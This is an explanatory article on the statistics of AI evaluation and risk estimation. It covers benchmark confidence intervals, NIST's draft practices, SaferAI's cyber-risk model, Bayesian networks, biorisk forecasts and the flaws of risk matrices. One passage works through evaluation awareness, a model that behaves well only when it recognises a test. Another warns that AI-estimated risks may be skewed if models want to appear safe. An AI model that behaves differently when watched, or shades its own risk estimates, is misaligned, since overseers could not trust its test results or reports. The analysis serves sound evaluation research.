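With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error nearly doubles. The 2,000 questions provide only as much information as about 540 unrelated ones, and the simple interval widens to about 0 to 14 per 1,000. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that conventional methods do not systematically account for such groupings, so evaluators may over- or underestimate a model's abilities.

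### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

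If a model always answers the same 80 questions correctly on a 100-question benchmark and always gets the other 20 wrong, it will score 80% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. But another 100 questions of the same kind might include more that it gets wrong, and the simple 95% interval for its generalized accuracy runs from 72% to 88%. Narrowing this interval requires adding new questions rather than rerunning the same ones.

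A second model might have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Its score will change from run to run, and repeating the questions does help. In general, with *n* questions and *K* trials of each, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

generalized accuracy: (B + W/K) / n

*W* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and *B* is the variance in the model's success rate across questions. *W* is zero for the first model, because all its variance is between questions, and *B* is zero for the second.

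Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. The simplest model of this kind assumes that the probability *p* of a correct answer depends on the ability of the language model and the difficulty of the question:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A mixed-effects model treats question difficulties as random draws from a population of questions, which allows conclusions about questions outside the benchmark. Other fields have long used such models. In defence testing, they can account for day-to-day changes in a system's performance, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*.

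NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different intervals. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but running more trials of each question narrowed them, and the mixed models narrowed them further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can then report that one model did better on these questions, but not that it is better at questions of this kind.

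The mixed models also show where the variation comes from. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The language models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. To better estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on tables and from repeated trials on logic.

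This extra precision depends on assumptions about, for example, how difficulty varies between questions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and that the checks may expose faults in the benchmark. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a set of slides from a talk, argues more strongly for statistical modelling. It accepts that the standard-error formulas in a 2024 Anthropic paper are correct, but criticises the paper's approach as too narrow, because established statistical models already handle nearly every variation of the problem.

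### Errors outside the interval

All of these intervals describe chance variation in the test as the evaluator ran it. If the test is misleading, running more trials will narrow the interval but won't correct the score.

One common reason a score understates a system's ability is that the evaluator did too little to draw that ability out. A model may fail a hacking task because the prompt was confusing or because it lacked a tool that a real attacker would give it. The International Network calls drawing out a model's abilities "capability elicitation" and warns that evaluators who neglect it may seriously underestimate a model. Evaluators can also go too far, adjusting the prompts until they suit the test questions and little else. The Network's guidance therefore asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

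Leaked test questions can also make a model look more able or safer than it is, so some evaluators keep their questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reports on a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against overinterpreting the early results because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks.

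Evaluation awareness can cause a much larger error than chance. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine in ten tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 1%. With 10,000 trials, the 95% interval would run from 0.8% to 1.2%, but the rate in real use would be 10%.

Real use may also differ from the test in its mix of questions. Of the 14 harmful answers in the hospital's test, 11 concerned doses for children. If 200 of the 2,000 questions were about children, the harmful rate was 55 per 1,000 for those questions and 1.7 per 1,000 for the rest. If half of real patients' questions are about children, the overall rate will be about 28 per 1,000, more than twice the upper end of the Wilson interval. An evaluator who knows the real mix can correct for this, but often nobody knows it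 before the chatbot is in use.

The product around a model can also affect its score. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeated the same prompts in different modalities (forms of input or output) and under different search conditions. An evaluator who tests only one combination has no direct evidence about the others.

### The draft of NIST AI 800-2

NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for running such tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of these practices, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and the comment period closed on March 31. The practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

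AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The announcements on NIST's website in early December 2026 did not include a final version, although the list may be incomplete. On November 24, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, another type of test ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

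NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, but some commenters have published their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft already recognises variation between repeated answers and between test questions. But the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Users can avoid giving an agent the tasks it always fails, but they can't do this if its failures are unpredictable.

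The researchers base this advice on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, since an average can hide a rare failure that deletes a company's database.

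The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society groups were more concerned about what evaluators choose to measure. They asked NIST to recommend tests for discrimination wherever AI systems help make important decisions, such as those about housing, loans or jobs. In their view, a well-run test can still miss the most serious harms if nobody considered civil rights when designing it. For example, a narrow interval around a model's overall accuracy would not reveal that the model recommends different neighbourhoods to Black and white home buyers.

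## How is a test score turned into a probability of harm?

A company deciding whether to release a model that solves 55% of a set of hacking tasks needs to know how much more damage hackers would do with its help. To put a figure on that, an analyst has to estimate how many people would attack, how often they would try, how much the model would improve their chances, and what each successful attack would cost.

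In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out six steps for estimating risk. The analyst first chooses scenarios, breaks each one into measurable factors, and estimates the risk without AI. The analyst then chooses test results that indicate what AI can do, asks experts how AI with those results would change each factor, and combines their answers in a simulation.

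### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. There can be hundreds of combinations (560 in SaferAI's example), so the analyst keeps those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. SaferAI ended up with nine scenarios for cyberattacks. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company's network, steals and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom.

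The expected yearly loss in a scenario is the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented version of the ransomware scenario, 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attempts and 10 successes, for an expected loss of $20 million a year.

This figure is the baseline, which assumes that AI gives attackers no useful help. SaferAI based its own baselines on statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had experts review them. To test one reviewer, it falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities he was due to check. He objected to all three, which is a good sign, though from only one person.

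The chance of success usually has parts of its own. SaferAI takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 tactics. Suppose the criminals can get into the network with a fake email, which works 25% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If they can try both, and the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

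1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.40

They then have to move through the network to the important files, which succeeds 25% of the time, and encrypt them, which succeeds 50% of the time. They need every step, so the analyst multiplies:

0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05

The calculation shows where the attack is most likely to fail. If AI raised the chance of moving through the network from 25% to 40%, and changed nothing else, the overall chance of success would rise from 5% to 8%.

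Splitting an attack into more steps gives experts narrower questions, which they find easier to answer, and helps defenders decide where to spend their money. But a list of steps will miss some routes that real attackers take, while an expert who estimates the overall chance may allow for those routes without naming them. Experts may also picture different versions of the same step, in which case the product of their answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

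### Asking experts what a score means

SaferAI asked experts to estimate how much a given benchmark score adds to a criminal's chance of success, because nobody can look this up. From about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, it chose Cybench, which has 40 exercises modelled on hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. AI models could still improve their scores on both at the time, and the tasks could be ranked by difficulty. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can trick an employee into revealing a password, so the experts had to extrapolate for steps like that.

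For each factor, the experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine an AI model that can reliably solve it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate the factor for attackers who have full use of that model. An expert might estimate that the chance of moving through the network is 25% without AI, 30% with a model that can solve an easy task, and 40% with one that can solve a hard task. For a model whose ability is halfway between those two models, the analyst would use 35%.

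This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates from specialists. SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses the differences, each expert makes a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates. Because everyone makes an estimate before the discussion, the first person to speak cannot set the starting point for the rest.

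For every estimate, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. For the overall chance of success, an expert might give a best guess of 8%, a range of 5% to 12%, and 70% confidence in that range. The protocol lets experts choose their own bounds because people tend to be overconfident when asked for a range at a set confidence level, such as 95%.

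Suppose the experts in the invented case expect AI to attract more criminals and help each of them do more. There are now 60 groups making 6 attempts each, and 8% of attempts succeed. That makes 360 attempts and 28.8 expected successes, so the expected loss is $57.6 million a year, 2.88 times the baseline.

The analyst can also work out how much each change contributed. The number of groups rose by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.6. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and dividing each logarithm by the total gives shares of about 17%, 38% and 44%. SaferAI uses the same calculation, a simple case of Shapley attribution, to see whether AI adds to a risk mainly through more attacks or better ones.

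### From single values to ranges

Every factor in the $57.6 million figure is a guess, so the figure is far less certain than it looks. The next step is to replace each guess with a range.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 40 to 90 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 3 to 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 4% to 16% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million to $4 million |
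| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $57.6 million | $16 million to $205 million |

The last range comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor, favoring values near the best guess, and multiplies them. One draw might be 70 attackers, 4 attempts, a 10% chance of success and $1.5 million in damage, which gives $42 million. The next might be 55 attackers, 9 attempts, 7% and $3 million, which gives $104 million. After many thousands of draws, the results show how likely each level of loss is.

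If each factor in the invented case has a 90% chance of being within its range, follows a lognormal distribution (so it is as likely to be double the best guess as half of it), and is independent of the other three, then 90% of the simulated losses fall between $16 million and $205 million. Multiplying the four lowest values together, and then the four highest, would give a much wider range, from $4.8 million to $691 million, but the four factors are rarely all low or all high.

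The average simulated loss is about $77 million, well above $57.6 million, because a few very high results pull it up. About 24% of the results are above $100 million, so the analyst can give a probability that yearly damage exceeds a specific sum, which is the kind of claim SaferAI is aiming for.

SaferAI uses different distributions from those in this example. It fits a beta distribution to probabilities, which keeps values between 0 and 1. For other quantities, it fits a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b*, and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are used together.

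The 24% is the probability that the *expected* yearly loss is above $100 million, given how little the experts know about the factors. It doesn't account for random variation in the actual loss. Even if the experts knew for certain that there would be 360 attempts, each with an 8% chance of success, the number of successes in a given year could easily be anywhere from 19 to 39.

The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. They may not be, since more criminals may try attacks that become more likely to succeed. With the same individual estimates but a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors (on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range would widen to between $8 million and $414 million, and the average would rise to about $118 million.

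### The cyber study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied the method to all nine scenarios. SaferAI and its partners approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated only the scenario about ransomware attacks on small companies, because a single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. This scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so it required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

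To cover the other scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They also had it estimate the risk in the ransomware scenario, to compare its answers with the human experts'. The AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

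Such gaps grow quickly when the factors are multiplied. If one group's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are all 70% below another's, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%, of the other's. In the study, the human experts in some cases predicted an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the AI did. The AI's answers were also less consistent. It sometimes predicted a lower risk from a model that could solve a harder task, although that model could by definition solve the easier ones too.

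The human experts also had lapses. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, as if AI would hold attackers back, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This measures agreement, not accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

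According to the AI-generated estimates, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated losses were higher still for models able to solve even the hardest tasks in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help beginners more than experienced attackers. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the estimates for that date no longer describe current AI.

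In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. The AI's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers found that part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the AI expressed its uncertainty. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, and the AI often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented case, narrowing every range towards its best guess would bring the average down from $77 million towards $57.6 million.

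The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up. But its nine scenarios leave out many kinds of attack, including any that only AI would make possible, and the experts' ranges may miss rare disasters. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider them more suitable for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most.

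### Bayesian networks

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They criticise AI companies for treating a model as safe until it reaches a certain ability and risky afterwards. They would rather estimate the probability that a risk has become intolerable and update that estimate as evidence comes in. They do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another.

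Suppose one node is whether an AI model gives criminals substantial help with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. An analyst starts with a probability of 30%. A phishing campaign succeeds 10% of the time if the model helps and 4% if it does not, so the overall chance is

0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 4% = 5.8%

Testers then run an exercise that a helpful model would pass 80% of the time and an unhelpful one 20% of the time. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it helps is now

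(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.63

and the chance of a successful campaign rises to about 7.8%. The analyst can add the results of other tests, incident reports or expert opinions in the same way.

A network can also represent causes that several steps share. For example, an attack might have two steps, each of which skilled attackers complete 80% of the time and unskilled attackers 20% of the time. If half of all attackers are skilled, the average success rate for each step is 50%. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would estimate a 25% chance of completing both. The correct answer is 34%, because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled and therefore likely to complete the second.

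The Berkeley paper uses phishing as its case study. Jackson and colleagues look separately at how realistic AI makes the messages, how well it tailors them to the victim, how much of the attack it automates, and how far AI-based defences offset these effects.

The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. A network can also require too many estimates. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them.

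Both proposals use a Bayesian network, though SaferAI's is a simple one that combines its estimates. They differ mainly in what they describe. SaferAI follows particular attacks step by step and gives its result as a sum of money. The Berkeley network describes the wider system of attackers, defences and AI abilities, and gives the probability of crossing a limit.

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the two methods in their report on the workshop with 22 experts. The comparison is not independent, because the group that wrote it includes developers of both methods. The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models, because a model that shows which defence works best may be a poor guide to whether a risk has crossed a limit. Since any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, many current estimates may be lower bounds, which can show that a risk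 is too high but not that it is acceptable.

The participants also doubted that more complicated risk models would be better. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume that the factors are uncorrelated. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating every correlation may add more uncertainty than it removes, so they suggest running several simpler models and comparing the results, as climate scientists do.

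### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers can also skip the chain of factors and ask people for the final probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people.

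The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. If the probabilities stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 3% to about 14%.

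The fivefold increase depends on the experts' view of what those abilities would lead to, so a model that showed those abilities in a test would not by itself confirm the 1.5%. The median also does not show how much the experts disagreed, so an evaluator who quotes it should give the spread of their answers.

The company Active Site later ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improves people's skills in a biology laboratory, which made it possible to check some related forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028.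 They also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the risk of an outbreak would only double. Laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs, so a fivefold improvement in a test does not imply a fivefold increase in risk.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The most basic objection is that nobody can check the estimates against outcomes. For example, a decade without a major human-caused epidemic would provide little evidence for or against the biological forecasts. The chance of such a decade is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Decades of further data would barely help show which estimate is right, and AI will have changed long before then.

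Supporters reply that researchers can check parts of a model by predicting the result of an uplift trial before it takes place, as the forecasters in effect did with Active Site's trial. For cyberattacks, SaferAI points out that some of its predictions are large enough to show up in security companies' records. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, something is wrong with the model. This is a good answer for frequent attacks, although AI and defences change at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise or fall. It is a weaker answer for epidemics, because a trial can check only the part of the estimate that concerns laboratory skills.

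Critics also worry about false precision. A figure of $57.6 million looks more exact than anyone's knowledge allows, and a more detailed model may only make it look better founded. Reporting the range of $16 million to $205 million helps, but the range covers only the uncertainty the experts expressed within the model. It excludes the uncertainty from attacks the analyst omitted or correlations the analyst set to zero.

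Estimates of how two security measures compare are often more reliable than estimates of the total loss. Suppose one measure would halve the criminals' chance of success and another would reduce the damage per attack by a quarter. The first prevents twice as much loss whether there are 60 criminal groups or 600, as long as the groups do not change their behaviour in response. But if the first measure costs $10 million a year, the total determines whether it is worth buying. It would save $28.8 million if the expected annual loss is $57.6 million, but only $8 million if that loss is $16 million.

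The estimates also depend on who gives them. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine accepted, and another nine might have given very different figures. Replacing them with AI lowered the estimated increase in risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular, especially if future models have an incentive to appear safe. SaferAI responds by publishing the estimates and the reasons for them, which makes the disagreement easier to study but does not settle it. Agreement can also be misleading. The biological forecasts moved closer together after participants saw the trial results and one another's answers, which could mean that they had learned something or that they had copied each other.

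The last objection is that a minister or journalist may quote SaferAI's figures without its warning against basing decisions on the exact numbers. A weak guess then carries more authority as "1.5%" than as "somewhat more likely". The reply is that people make decisions about AI with or without numerical estimates. A company that releases a model without estimating the risk has still judged it acceptable, and outsiders have less to criticise when there is no written estimate.

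The history of nuclear power partly supports this reply. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in this way. Critics attacked its figures, and in January 1979 the commission stopped treating its overall risk estimate as reliable. But the study had also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

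The comparison with reactors is limited because engineers could test valves and pumps one at a time, while much of the uncertainty about AI misuse is about what people will choose to do. For now, the estimates are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for judging whether a risk is below a fixed limit. When reasonable choices about which experts to consult or which correlations to assume change the estimate tenfold, an evaluator may do better to report a broad range than a single figure.

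## What does a rating such as "low" or "critical" tell a reader?

Many evaluators report a single word instead of a range. These ratings are meant only to rank risks, and a common method of assigning them sometimes puts risks in the wrong order.

### How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, used to rate risks. The evaluator divides each axis into bands, typically three to eight according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, and chooses a rating for each cell in advance. To rate a risk, the evaluator picks a likelihood band and a severity band and reads the rating from the cell where they meet.

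Many risk matrices use colours. In the oil industry, green usually means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means unacceptable, according to a summary of *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2013) published by SPE, a professional society for petroleum engineers. Each colour therefore combines an estimate of the risk with somebody's decision about how much risk to accept. A reader who would accept less risk cannot tell from "green" how large the risk is.

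Cells also hide large differences. One scale in the summary calls every loss above $20 million "catastrophic", so a loss just over $20 million gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the Macondo oil-well blowout.

### How a matrix can reverse two risks

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, and rates a risk "high" if both are above 0.5, "low" if both are below 0.5, and "medium" otherwise.

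| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.47 | Medium |
| B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |

Risk A has almost twice the expected harm of risk B but gets the lower rating. Moving the cut would fix this pair but create the same problem for others. For example, risks with an expected harm of 0.25 lie on a curve through (0.25, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.25). Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that cell borders can't follow such a curve, because it slopes downwards and they are horizontal or vertical.

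Cox therefore set out three conditions that a matrix could still meet. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, green must not change directly to red, and risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least where they are clearly red or clearly green. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. The least likely row and the least severe column are green, the cell for the most likely and most severe risks is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

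Even this matrix ranks some yellow risks above green risks with greater expected harm. If its bands are equal thirds, a risk with likelihood 0.33 and severity 0.99 is green, with an expected harm of about 0.33. A risk whose likelihood and severity are both 0.34 is yellow, with an expected harm of about 0.12.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, so the leak with the larger single spill gets the higher rating. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. An evaluator could similarly underrate the risk from a chatbot that does slight harm in a very large number of conversations.

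Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, a case in which Cox called them "worse than useless." Suppose likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. On the two-by-two matrix, every "low" risk then has an expected harm above 0.125, and every "medium" risk is below that. Someone who used the ratings to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

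It is less clear how often matrices rank a smaller risk above a larger one in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a matrix on 12 infections transmitted by donated blood, where the more severe infections were generally rarer. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix correctly placed the medium risks above the low ones. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections that followed the same trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, accepts most of the criticism but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it does not reflect real use.

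A rating can also depend on who assigns it. Suppose a wrong dose from the hospital's chatbot does no harm 99 times in 100 and kills the patient the other time. One assessor may rate the severity as "negligible", thinking of the usual outcome, and another as "critical", thinking of the worst one. Cox warned that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings for reasons like this.

### Why ranks should not be multiplied

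Organisations often turn the bands into ranks and multiply them to get a score. The scale in SPE's summary gives 4 points to a probability of 10% to 20% and 6 points to one above 40%. A loss of $5 million to $20 million gets 5 points, and anything larger gets 6. A 15% chance of losing $1 billion therefore scores 4 × 6 = 24, while a 50% chance of losing $10 million scores 6 × 5 = 30. The second risk ranks higher, even though its expected loss is $5 million and the first's is $150 million.

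The order of two risks can also depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst score. Suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 1 to 5 and then multiplied. If 5 is the worst score, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 gets 5, and a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 2 gets 6, so the second risk ranks as worse. If the same bands are renumbered so that 1 is the worst score, the first risk gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the second gets 3 × 4 = 12. Lower products are now worse, so the first risk ranks as worse. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 papers that recommended risk matrices and found that 5 of them used 1 for the worst band.

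Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies a rank for severity by ranks for other factors, including how easily people can detect the failure. A lethal failure can get a low score because it is easy to detect. Averaging ranks is no more reliable, because the choice of labels can change which system looks worse.

Adding likelihood and severity ranks can work if every step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a risk that becomes one step more likely and one step less severe has roughly the same expected harm. The sum then shows the risk's order of magnitude, but only because each rank stands for a range of numerical values.

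### Levels with numbers attached

The main way to make a rating more precise is to tie each level to a numerical range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this in a framework based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. The highest of its nine likelihood levels covers probabilities from 1 in 10 up to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on in tenfold steps down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest level covers probabilities of 1 in a trillion or less, which leaves a gap between the bottom two levels.

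The framework also has six severity levels, and a matrix assigns a risk level from 0 to 9 to each combination of severity and likelihood. The table gives the minimum harm for each severity level and its risk level at two of the likelihood levels.

| Severity | Deaths | Damage | Risk level at 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Risk level at 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 4 | 0 |
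| Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 5 | 1 |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 6 | 2 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 7 | 4 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 8 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | 9 | 7 |

The $40 billion figure looks like a mistake for $400 billion, because the levels above and below value a death at $10 million. An assessor who used the printed figure would rate a $100 billion loss one level too high.

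Each likelihood is the chance of a harm of a particular severity within a stated period, so two assessors of the hospital's chatbot would no longer confuse the usual outcome with the worst one. The period matters because a 3% chance each year becomes a 14% chance over five years, which is one level higher on the scale. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands suit new risks because an exact probability would be falsely precise.

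Bands make reversals easier to see but do not prevent them. A 9% chance of 39,000 deaths gets risk level 6 and an 11% chance of 800 deaths gets level 7, although the expected deaths are about 3,500 and 88. The combined level also does not distinguish likelier, smaller harms from rarer, larger ones. Level 4 could mean a 1 in 200 chance of 100 deaths or a 1 in 50 million chance of 100 million deaths. An evaluator should therefore report the likelihood and severity levels, with their bands, alongside the combined level.

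When several scenarios concern the same feature of an AI system, the framework reports the highest risk level among them. This prevents a serious risk from being hidden by an average, but it makes the result depend on how assessors divide up the scenarios. For example, a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths has risk level 6. If an assessor splits it into ten scenarios with a 0.5% chance each, each scenario has level 5, so the framework reports level 5. The framework also counts the scenarios in each cell, and that count would show all ten.

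### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 risks on a five-level severity scale. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

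The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
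| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how severe the harm might be over the next five years. For discrimination by AI, one expert put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe", and a single rating of "substantial" would have left out the points on "severe".

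The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies from one another.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, and 21.0% for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, both figures fell to 12%. The probabilities for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. These probabilities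 cannot be added because one disaster could count under several risks.

The study also reports average severity on the scale from 1 to 5. Averaging treats the levels as equally spaced. The five risks with the highest averages scored almost the same, from 3.44 to 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophic harm ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%.

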